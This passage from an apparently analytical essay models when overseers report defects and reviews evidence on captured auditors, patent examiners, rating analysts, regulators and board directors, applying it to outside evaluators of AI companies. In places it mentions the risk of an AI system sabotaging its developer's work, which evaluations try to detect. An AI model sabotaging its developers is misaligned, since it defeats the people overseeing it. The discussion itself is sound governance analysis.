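Solving for *R* gives *R* > *L*/*p* − (1 − *a*)(*G* + *S*)/*a*. With the same illustrative numbers, *L* = 10 and *G* + *S* = 26, the overseer at *a* = 0.8 reports if *R* is above 10/*p* − 6.5.

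| Case | *p* | *R* needed at *a* = 0.8 | *R* above which she reports at any *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 0.1 | 93.5 | 100 |
| Starting case | 0.3 | 26.8 | 33.3 |
| Strong evidence | 0.9 | 4.6 | 11.1 |
| Starting case, but she counts all later responses at half | 0.3 | 60.2 | 66.7 |

In the starting case, the industry's respect for a vindicated critic has to be nearly three times its displeasure at being criticised. With strong evidence, less than half is enough. The last column matters because above *L*/*p* the industry's expected reaction favours reporting. Even an overseer who cares only about that reaction will then report, so overseers don't need to be independent of the industry's esteem.

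But *p* is the chance that the defect is real multiplied by the chance that someone will confirm it if it is real. An evaluator who is 90% sure of a defect but sees a one-in-three chance that anyone will confirm it has a *p* of 0.3, so she needs *R* to be about 27. Professional respect therefore helps most when other people can check the finding.

### Too few auditors

In AI, the case for insiders is often an argument about staffing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a system of outside auditors with deep access to AI companies. They warned that many experts own equity in these companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. This warning is about equity and doesn't extend to friendships or hopes of a job. They also suggested that if a long cooling-off period would be too restrictive for recent employees, those employees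 could work as subcontractors on specific technical questions while someone else leads the audit.

In the earlier example, if the engineer tells a lead auditor with no ties to the industry about everything she notices, and the lead auditor reports 95% of it, the public learns of 76% of the subtle defects. If she passes on only the 60% she would have reported herself, the public learns of about 46%, slightly less than if she worked alone. The arrangement therefore helps only if she is franker with the lead auditor than she would be in public. Brundage and colleagues recognise that the lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. They suggest that lead auditors could sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

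Restrictions on later employment could also shrink the pool of candidates. De Chiara and Schwarz point out that regulators may accept lower pay now because they expect well-paid industry jobs later. An evaluation organisation that barred its staff from taking such jobs might have to pay more or hire less capable people.

Brundage and colleagues also make a version of Fama's argument, that auditors' reputations rest "almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments." A small field may help, since people soon hear about careless work, but the people who judge an auditor's work may also be friends of the people she criticised. Brundage and colleagues would supplement reputation with public registers of conflicts of interest, and they note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems elsewhere. Some of Brundage's many co-authors work at METR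 and at Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, so they know the work well and have a stake in how people regard it.

The main objection is that events rarely confirm findings about AI risk quickly. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. If a model fails six months after a favourable audit, the auditor can reasonably say that the system had changed since she examined it. Judgements about unlikely disasters are even harder to check. If an evaluator puts the chance of serious sabotage at 5% and none occurs, we learn very little about whether she was right, and a colleague who said 0.1% will look just as good.

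Findings that others can repeat or check in a company's own logs don't have this problem, so an evaluator who wants the industry's respect may have good reason to be tough about them.

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could extend that incentive to less obvious findings. It would resemble the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, created after the Enron accounting scandal, and could re-examine audits without waiting for an accident. If that raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.6, the respect needed at *a* = 0.8 would fall from about 27 to about 10. But the reviewers would need enough expertise to recognise a missed defect, and they might hesitate to report it if they came from the same professional community.

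## The view that money, access and legal power matter more than esteem

On a third view, an overseer's standing among her colleagues has little effect on her work, whereas critics and defenders of insiders both assume the effect is large. On this view, overseers are weak because the companies they oversee pay them, can deny them access, or are free to ignore them, and a different social circle would change little.

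The earlier model of an overseer's decision can show when this would be true. In that model, reporting a defect costs her only the industry's esteem, *L*, multiplied by the weight she puts on it, *a*. Now let *D* be what she also loses in fees and access. She feels that loss whoever's opinion she values, so she reports if

(1 − *a*) *p* (*G* + *S*) > *aL* + *D*

In the starting case, *L* is 10 and *p*(*G* + *S*), her unweighted advantage with outsiders from reporting, is 7.8. If *D* is 10, she keeps silent even if she cares nothing for the industry's esteem. She would also keep silent if she ended all her friendships there and *L* fell to zero. If *D* is 3, she reports as long as *a* is below about 0.27, so her regard for the industry matters again. The third view therefore amounts to a claim that *D* is usually large.

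### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for this view comes from a field experiment in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant the experiment covered hired and paid a private audit firm, which measured its air and water pollution in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. A plant could shop around for a lenient firm. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

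Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these arrangements. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work and a modest profit. Technical staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

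Late in the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. The back-checkers found that 59% of them were over the limit. Auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

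| Late in the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did.

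Better auditors might have chosen to work under the new rules, so Duflo and colleagues looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules. A firm can employ several teams, so this comparison doesn't necessarily follow the same individuals. But the auditors under both sets of rules came from one profession, and often from one firm, so the gain came from the rules.

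About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and seem to have come from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

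The regulator's habits may explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was above ten times the limit. Truthful audits apparently changed plants' behavior only where the plants expected punishment, which suggests that accurate reports are worth much less when nobody will act on them.

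### What the experiment leaves open

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though there are some hints. After falling through the first year, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. There is also tentative evidence that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised someone might check them there too.

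Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the audit reform depend on one another. Auditors could take higher pay and still invent readings if nobody checked them. Back-checks alone would do little if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would continue to attract business. This is a reason to doubt that pooled funding for AI evaluators would achieve much if companies still picked them.

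The experiment also didn't vary whose esteem the auditors depended on. That would have required a group of equally skilled auditors from outside the profession. The large gains among insiders show that rules can matter a great deal, but outsiders might have done even better under the same rules.

Random assignment may have worked partly by weakening relationships between auditors and plant managers. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. They present their experiment as a test of whether better incentives can overcome such ties. But an auditor assigned at random was also less likely to have a long relationship with a plant's managers than one the managers had picked.

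The biggest obstacle to applying the result to AI is that some judgements, such as whether an AI would sabotage its developer's work, can't be checked by repeating a measurement. In Gujarat, a back-checker can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet ten days later, and most of the false readings were probably not honest mistakes. In the terms of the model, back-checks raised *p* and central payment cut *D*, and both changes favour reporting. The Gujarat rules might work well for AI tests that others can rerun, but much less well for the ambiguous findings where esteem should matter most.

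### Evaluators who enter by invitation

AI evaluators are in some ways more exposed than the Gujarat auditors were, because the auditors' visits had a basis in law, whereas AI companies usually control the terms of outside evaluations. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that these evaluations typically happen when a company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them.

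METR's pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, from September 2026 shows how much those terms can cover (METR, 2026). METR examined the model's AI research abilities under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic gave it ten business days of access to the model for a small number of tests, but METR relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same limits would have applied to an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic.

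METR's terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access and gave up any veto over their conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and used that right heavily in METR's November assessment. It also chooses its evaluators. Besides METR, it has taken on Accenture and SecureBio, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

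SE Gyges argues that embedding METR's evaluators in Anthropic isn't regulation, because a company cannot opt out of oversight that the law requires. SE Gyges expects METR's staff to know that if they are too difficult, "they can simply be kicked out of Anthropic." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government, which can punish people, and that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

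SE Gyges also points out that the free tokens METR accepts are AI companies' main product. METR has about 35 employees, which SE Gyges considers far too few to keep track of a company that employs thousands.

Yet SE Gyges lists the lack of legal force last and calls it the least of the objections, while describing METR's personal ties to Anthropic as the "most serious". Someone who held the third view strictly would reverse that order, and would expect METR to become an effective check once a statute guaranteed its access. Even then, SE Gyges would presumably want METR to recuse itself.

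It is also unclear how often companies punish critics by withdrawing access. Anthropic widened METR's access despite earlier criticism, which is some evidence against a large *D*, at least at one company in one year. However, a threat can work even if no one carries it out, and evaluators who softened their findings to keep access would have left no visible dispute.

Anthropic's mix of evaluators could help test the third view. It pays Accenture, whose consultants may care little about what AI researchers think of them, but not METR, some of whose staff have close friends at AI companies. When both examine the same system, Accenture should be more lenient if money matters more than esteem, while METR should be more lenient if esteem matters more, especially on ambiguous findings. The comparison would be rough, since the two differ in expertise and Accenture may hope for other business from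 Anthropic.

### Reports that nobody has to act on

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an evaluator reports 60% of the serious defects she finds and the company fixes half of those, or 30% of all she found. If she became independent enough to report 95%, the share fixed would rise to 47.5%. If she still reported 60% but a regulator made the company fix 95% of those, it would rise to 57%. If the company fixed only one in five reported defects, the share fixed could not exceed 20%, even if she were independent enough to report every defect.

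So far, the law does little to force AI developers to accept oversight. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual audits from 2028 by competent, financially independent auditors. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state approve verification organisations, but no company has to use one. A bill in Congress would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months.

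Kalkar and colleagues propose giving evaluators firmer rights. An evaluator would state in advance what information she needs, and a public or standalone oversight body would check that the request was proportionate. If the company objected, it would have to propose an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator could also formally conclude that she had too little evidence to judge, so a company would gain nothing by withholding it. These measures would make *D* smaller, because a company could no longer shut out a critic at will.

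### Whether anyone uses the power

The main reply to the third view is that someone has to decide to use a legal power, and that person also has colleagues and career hopes. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and could fine or close plants whose audits showed violations. In practice, its review of audits was "mostly pro forma." Industry asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up, but it lost.

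The regulator neglected the audits because it believed, correctly, that they were inaccurate, so its neglect doesn't mean that it was protecting its friends. It was willing to punish plants, and about 10% of them had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the experiment. Its inaction on the audits shows that severe penalties can exist on paper alongside an audit system that everyone involved considers useless. Some bank examiners have also left strong powers unused, and bad information is a less obvious excuse in their case.

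Discretion would be hard to remove from AI regulation. An official deciding whether to halt a release would often have to act on ambiguous evidence about a harm that might appear years later, if at all. She might have more to lose than an evaluator, because the industry would probably resent a mistaken halt more than a mistake in an evaluator's report. Any second opinion she sought might come from the same small field. Kalkar and colleagues propose that panels of other approved evaluators settle technical disputes over findings, but warn that the current pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with company staff.

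In the model, a law that guaranteed pay and access would cut *D* to zero and leave *a* and *L* unchanged. Two overseers in the starting case might have *a* at 0.4 and 0.8. When *D* is 10, both keep silent, so anyone comparing them would conclude that esteem makes no difference. If *D* falls to zero, only the overseer with *a* at 0.4 reports.

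## Do regulators go easy on firms that may hire them?

For government regulators, *D* is close to zero. The firms they oversee don't usually pay their salaries directly, and the law gives them access whether or not a firm likes what they write. If regulators are still lenient, there must be another cause, and researchers have mostly studied the hope of a job at one of those firms.

According to the quid pro quo hypothesis, regulators go easy on firms that may later hire them, so those who leave for industry should have softer records than their colleagues. The schooling hypothesis, under which firms want people who know the rules, predicts that those who leave will have tougher records. When enforcement is intense, fewer regulators should leave for industry under the quid pro quo hypothesis, and more under the schooling hypothesis.

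Both could also be true of the same person, who might be soft on one firm and hard on the rest.

### Patent examiners

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office, whose examiners decide whether an invention gets a patent and how much the patent covers. Most join straight from university, and many leave for much better-paid jobs at law firms that file applications for inventors. The office's letters list both the examiner and the law firm on the cover sheet, so each side knows who it is dealing with. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but this is mostly a formality.

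In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over a million patent applications from November 2001 to the end of 2015. The patent office granted 63% of them, and examiners who later went to work for law firms handled 7%. These examiners granted applications from the firm that later hired them more often than they granted those from other firms, and more often than other examiners granted applications from that same firm. The difference was 8.5 percentage points with the strictest controls and 11.9 with the loosest.

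Examiners' future employers don't seem to have sent them better applications. The patent office assigns applications within each narrow technical group more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. Later patents also cited the resulting patents 21–27% less, and they should have cited them more if the applications had been better. Examiners also seem to have narrowed these patents less. On average, examination adds about 65 words of qualifying language to a patent's shortest independent claim, which is a self-contained statement of what the patent covers. It added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the firm later hired the examiner, though errors in the text data make this result less reliable.

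The leniency averaged 7.4 points in years when private-sector job growth was weak and 16 points in years when it was strong. We should expect this change if the prospect of a job is influencing the same examiner's work. The kind of person who becomes an examiner can't easily explain it. An examiner might also favour a firm and then join it because they get on well with its lawyers, but friendship has no obvious reason to follow the business cycle.

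An examiner can't know which firm will have a vacancy, so she might want to please several. Tabakovic and Wollmann reasoned that people choose jobs largely by location, and that an examiner who ended up at a Chicago firm had probably considered other firms in Chicago. They excluded the firm that hired each examiner and found that her grant rate was 5.0 percentage points higher for firms in the same ZIP code as her future employer, and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city. Examiners who later left for law firms also granted more patents to firms near the university they had attended, while examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The examiners had chosen their universities before they decided any applications, so leniency towards a firm can't have caused the link between where they studied and which firms received more patents.

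The main weakness is that the data show where examiners went to work, but not what they wanted or what anyone promised them. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that no deal is necessary, since an examiner may just avoid annoying someone she is about to ask for a favour.

Patents granted by the examiners who left were later cited 6–9% more often overall than those their colleagues granted. This could mean that the examiners who left were better judges of applications except when a likely employer had filed them, though Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from it. The total damage was limited because these examiners handled few of the applications. Even if they had favoured every applicant by 8.5 percentage points, the office's overall grant rate would have risen by only about 0.6 points.

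### Credit rating analysts

Analysts at credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and some later join the firms they rated. The borrowers usually pay the agency, which creates a separate conflict of interest, but analysts at the same agency share that conflict, so it cannot explain differences between them.

*Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) measured how far analysts' ratings departed from those of other agencies before the analysts changed jobs. Analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers but not those of other firms. The effect was modest; Tabakovic and Wollmann put it at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in ratings.

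Cornaggia and colleagues found that the inflated ratings also became less informative, judged against market measures of the hiring firms' credit quality. That counts against the possibility that analysts became more optimistic about a firm for good reasons and then wanted to work there.

Equity analysts show a similar bias. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (2019) found that in the year before analysts joined a firm they covered, their earnings forecasts, price targets and recommendations for that firm were more optimistic than other analysts'.

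In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) found evidence for both hypotheses in one group of people. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings they made from 2000 to 2009 of securitised debt, which banks bundle together and sell to investors. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that sold deals Moody's had rated, and 13% joined a bank whose deals they had rated themselves.

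A separate team at Moody's later corrected ratings, so the size of the corrections shows how accurate an analyst was. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than colleagues rating similar products were 5.5 percentage points (78%) more likely to be hired by one of these banks. The link also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' eventual losses, which the correction team could not influence.

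This could simply mean that good analysts get good jobs, so Kempf followed the same analysts as their job prospects changed. She used two kinds of events that had little to do with the analysts' own work: sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and the departure to banks of colleagues who had started in the same year but rated different kinds of securities. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, her ratings became 38–44% more accurate. This is the best evidence for the schooling hypothesis because it compares each analyst with herself.

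But there was also some evidence for the quid pro quo hypothesis. Optimism about a particular bank's deals improved an analyst's chance of a job at that bank, while general optimism did not improve her chance of a bank job. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kempf accepts that analysts do worse on their future employer's securities in their last year, but argues that they rarely rate a future employer before they move. Such ratings may be rare, but nearly half the analysts who joined a prestigious bank had rated its deals at some point.

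The larger problem is that ratings of securitised debt in those years proved disastrously generous, and the study can't detect generosity that all the analysts shared. Kempf compared each analyst with colleagues who were rating similar products at the same time, so even the most accurate analyst at Moody's could have been much too lenient.

### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, by deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), is the best-known evidence that regulators who later leave are tougher enforcers. They traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the data, 58% were still at the SEC, 31% had left for private law firms, and the rest had gone elsewhere.

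The study measured the SEC's toughness by the damages it collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. It ignored whether the SEC won because 93% of cases settled, and a settlement can follow from either strong or weak pressure.

Lawyers who left for law firms had about the same outcomes as the others, except that their cases brought in more money when there were any damages. The differences were larger between lawyers who joined different law firms. Those who later joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile for how often it had defended against the SEC, rather than one in the middle, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The last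 of these falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A firm that defends clients against the SEC has good reason to want a lawyer who knows how to build a strong case. But it might just pick the toughest lawyers, in which case the prospect of the job didn't make anyone tougher. deHaan and colleagues' results held when they tried to control for ability, using lawyers' education and experience and a model of who was likely to leave. They also argue that the distinction doesn't matter much for policy, because the SEC gets tough enforcement either way. That seems only half right, because barring SEC lawyers from moving to these firms would make current ones less tough only if the prospect of a job is what makes them tough.

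The study also looked for situations in which leniency would be most tempting, and some results went the other way:

- Among lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those based in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, had fewer cases with criminal proceedings than the main result would predict.
- The SEC collected lower damages when the law firms on the other side employed more former SEC lawyers.
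- Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive. But only 15 of them had both last-year and earlier cases in the sample, and for those 15 there was no detectable difference.

These scattered results come from about fifteen tests, and roughly one might look significant by chance. The result about former SEC lawyers is still interesting because it may have little to do with jobs. An SEC lawyer facing an old colleague might go easier on him out of friendship, even if he can't offer her a job.

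The most important limitation is that nobody in the sample joined a law firm they had litigated against. So the study couldn't test whether lawyers are lenient towards their future employers, which is the kind of leniency the patent and rating studies found.

The study also covers only the later stages of enforcement, because the SEC doesn't disclose the cases it investigates and drops. Dropping a case is about as lenient as a lawyer can be. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage." To try to address this gap, deHaan and colleagues looked at scandals with heavy press coverage, which the SEC could hardly have dropped. If lawyers normally showed leniency by dropping cases, they might have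 to show it in these cases through milder charges. The charges weren't milder, but this is an indirect test.

### Bank regulators and the heads of agencies

Three other studies measure whole workforces, firms or agencies, so they say less about what any one regulator did.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 CVs of current and former US bank regulators, collected from a professional networking site. It compares moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each regulator took in each state and year. More people moved from regulation to the private sector when enforcement was intense, and even more moved the other way. The quid pro quo hypothesis predicts fewer departures at such times, so the result favours the schooling hypothesis.

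This is weak evidence about individual regulators, as Lucca and colleagues acknowledge. When an agency gets tough, banks may need staff who understand its demands, but they could still hire its most lenient employees. Lucca and colleagues also mention a 1986 study of the Federal Communications Commission, which found that commissioners who later worked in the industry shifted their votes towards it in their final year.

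Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as senior executives. In the quarter after a hire, the firm's risk fell and its risk management activity increased, especially if the new executive came from an agency that monitors such risk directly. A firm that hired a regulator to reward leniency would have no particular reason to become safer. Shive and Forster also found little evidence of less enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire.

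That last result tests the quid pro quo hypothesis fairly directly, because it concerns the firm that did the hiring. But the data cover only enforcement that regulators made public. Much bank supervision is confidential, so researchers can't count the concerns that examiners quietly drop.

The largest reported differences are among the heads of agencies. *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025) summarises research on the people who led 50 US federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. It defines revolving-door regulators as leaders who worked in the private sector for more than six consecutive months both before and after running an agency. An earlier draft, *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway* (Duchin and Wang, 2024), found that agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under such leaders and imposed penalties worth 486% more. It compared each agency with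 itself under other leaders and allowed for differences between years.

I wouldn't put much weight on the 486% gap, since a few very large penalties could produce it. The draft also gives its sample size as roughly 500 regulators in one place and 1,338 in another. More importantly, an agency's output depends on thousands of people besides its head, and a president who wants active enforcement may prefer candidates from the private sector. The measure also mixes past experience with future job prospects.

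Agencies were also 45–60% more likely to write rules of above-average complexity under revolving-door leaders. Duchin and Wang suggest that complicated rules raise the market value of people who understand them. More enforcement isn't always better oversight, because regulators who want industry jobs might serve the public badly by writing needlessly complicated rules rather than by being lenient.

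### One likely employer or a broad market

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) points out that the revolving door looks better at some agencies than at others. The kind of decision may explain more than the agency does. An overseer seems most likely to be lenient when she is judging a particular firm that might hire her, and most likely to be diligent when many employers can see her work and reward skill.

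Simple arithmetic shows why. Imagine an overseer who would be equally happy to work for any of *N* firms. Going easy on one of them raises her chance of an offer there by *d*. It also lowers her chance of an offer from each of the others by *e*, because they see careless or servile work. She gains offers on balance if

*d* > (*N* − 1) *e*

As an invented example, suppose *d* is 10 percentage points and *e* is 1 point. With 20 possible employers, leniency would gain her 10 points and lose her 19, so she does better by being diligent. With five, it would lose her only 4, so she does better by being lenient. If the other firms never see her work, *e* is zero and she does better by being lenient however many possible employers she has.

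The last case may explain the patent examiners. Many law firms hire them, so a broad market exists, but few of those firms have reason to study how an examiner treated somebody else's application. Future employers could judge Moody's analysts and SEC lawyers much more easily, because Moody's published its ratings and later corrected them in public, and SEC lawyers do much of their work in open court.

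| Study | Did it test leniency towards a future employer? | Does the result fit the pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Yes | Mostly, but leniency spread to other likely employers |
| Cornaggia and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Kempf | Yes | Yes, for both leniency and diligence |
| deHaan and colleagues | No, since no lawyer joined a firm he or she had opposed | Yes, for diligence only |
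| Lucca and colleagues | No | Compatible, but it can't identify who was tough |
| Shive and Forster | Yes, using public enforcement | No, unless the leniency was confidential |
| Duchin and colleagues | No | Compatible, but it measures whole agencies |

Only Kempf's study found both parts of the pattern in the same people, so the evidence for the pattern comes largely from one agency in one decade.

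Research on federal pay fits this question least well, because the leniency it reports is towards an industry rather than a particular employer. US law restricts what federal employees can do after leaving once their salary passes a threshold. *Closing the Revolving Door*, by Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, found that salaries cluster just below that threshold, as if employees were protecting their chance of an outside job. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) describes a further finding, that regulators protect this chance by being more lenient towards the companies they regulate.

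It also seems to conflict with the SEC results. Duchin and Wang's review of earlier research reports that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions once they faced stricter limits on later employment. If the hope of a job made SEC lawyers tougher, limiting that hope should have led to fewer actions. Both results can be right if lawyers show leniency by not filing cases and show skill in the cases they do file. Nobody is embarrassed when a lawyer doesn't file a case, and no future employer can mark the lawyer down for it. This would be consistent with the arithmetic, because *e* is close to zero for work that nobody sees, but the SEC litigation data would then miss the decisions where leniency is most likely.

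The communications commissioners don't fit well either. Nor do the state insurance commissioners in another study that Duchin and Wang cite, who were more lenient if they later moved to the private sector. Both groups work in public and oversee many firms. But a broad market encourages diligence only if firms pay for skill, and perhaps firms in those industries value a friendly commissioner more than a skilled one. In that case every firm would reward leniency and *e* would be negative.

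### The market for AI evaluators

A handful of companies are the main employers of people who can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, so *N* is small and nearly every evaluation of such a system concerns a company the evaluator might like to join. By contrast, the examiners who left the patent office handled only 7% of its applications. A bias of the same size would therefore matter much more in AI, because it would affect a much larger share of decisions.

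An embedded evaluator is the most exposed to the pressure to go easy on a possible employer. She may spend months judging one company in front of the people who would interview her, while rival companies see only a redacted report. If the rivals can't tell what she left out, their opinion of her work can do little to discourage leniency. If she would be happy to work at any of the leading companies, the patent results suggest she might go easier on all of them.

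Several things could reduce the incentive to go easy on AI companies. These companies need people who can find flaws in their systems, and Kempf's results suggest that employers who reward accuracy can have a large effect. Evaluation organisations, government institutes and universities also hire evaluators, so *N* is larger than the number of AI companies. A company might also think better of an evaluator who had been hard on its competitor, though it might worry about what she would write about its own models.

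Accuracy is rewarded at Moody's because someone later checks the ratings against events. AI evaluators face a similar check only on tests that others can rerun. Evaluators' career hopes could therefore improve the technical parts of a report but weaken its conclusion.

It will be hard to find out whether AI evaluators go easy on companies that may hire them. The best test would use the patent study's approach and compare how the same evaluator treats the company that later hires her and the companies that don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in patents, a simple comparison would need roughly 470 decisions about future employers and as many about other firms. METR's pilot covered only four companies. If a study in the next few years finds no leniency among AI evaluators, the most likely explanation is that it had too little data.

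All of these studies measure job prospects, which are only part of esteem and also involve money. A patent examiner two years into the job earns about $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at as much as $160,000. An examiner who favours a law firm may therefore want the salary and not care at all what its lawyers think of her. If so, the patent results support the view that money matters more than esteem.

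Most of the comparisons would also miss an effect of esteem that was the same for everyone in an agency. deHaan and colleagues compared SEC lawyers who left with those who stayed. If both groups wanted the respect of opposing lawyers and softened their cases equally to get it, the study would have found no difference between them.

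## Do directors who want the respect of other directors monitor less?

Company boards come closer than patent offices to separating respect from salary. An independent director usually has a career elsewhere, with no job at the company and no significant business with it. Her legal duty is to oversee its executives on behalf of shareholders. In surveys that Levit and Malenko cite, directors ranked prestige, connections and intellectual stimulation above pay as reasons to serve. But to join another board, she needs someone to recommend her, often an executive or a fellow director who has seen how she treats management.

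A director therefore has two audiences. The first is executives and other directors, who correspond to the industry in the earlier model of an overseer's decision. The second is shareholders, who have some power over her because they can sue her or vote against her. Board seats also carry fees, so studies of directors can't completely rule out money as a motive.

### The cost of curbing a chief executive

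In *Keeping Directors in Line* (2003), James Westphal and Poonam Khanna tried to find out what happens to directors who displease other directors. They surveyed directors of US companies about changes that limit managers' power, including dismissing the chief executive, having someone else chair the board, and repealing a poison pill (a defence against hostile takeovers).

Directors who had taken part in such changes reported worse treatment on the other boards where they served. Westphal and Khanna measured this by asking about small slights, for example whether colleagues had left a director out of informal meetings, stopped seeking her opinion, or ignored her comments in the boardroom. Directors who had experienced more of these slights were less likely to take part in similar changes later.

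A difficult personality could explain why a director was slighted, because someone who is hard to work with might both force through a change and miss out on invitations. It explains her later retreat less well, since a naturally combative director would presumably have carried on. She also lost no fees because of the slights, at least at first. The study is therefore unusually good evidence that losing esteem can by itself deter an overseer, though it relies on directors' own accounts of how others treated them.

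The loss can also hurt her career. Over two years, Westphal and Ithai Stern tracked which directors won seats on boards where a fellow director was chief executive or helped choose new members. According to Emerald Publishing's summary, they controlled for friendship, management experience and elite social status. Directors who flattered their peers, and those who challenged management less, were more likely to get the seats.

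These studies describe an older corporate world. For most of the twentieth century, a few well-connected directors, whom sociologists called the "inner circle," linked nearly every major US company. Chu and Davis (2016) found that this circle disappeared in the 2000s, when boards stopped preferring well-connected candidates. Shunning probably matters less to a director whose colleagues don't all know one another. AI's professional community may resemble the older boards more than today's in how many of its members know one another.

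### Votes in Chinese boardrooms

Researchers rarely see how individual directors vote, because companies in most countries keep board votes private. But since 2004, China's securities regulator has required listed companies to publish dissenting votes, along with the directors' names and reasons. Jiang, Wan and Zhao used these records in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* to find 859 proposals between 2004 and 2012 on which at least one independent director abstained or voted against.

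Such dissent happened in only about 0.6% of board meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. The study mainly compares independent directors voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain the results. On proposals that split the independent directors, a given director had a 34% chance of dissenting on average.

| Director, compared with colleagues voting on the same proposal | Difference in the chance of dissent |
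|---|---|
| Ten years older | 2.8 points lower |
| In her first term | About 5 points lower |
| More press mentions (by one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| More board seats (by one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

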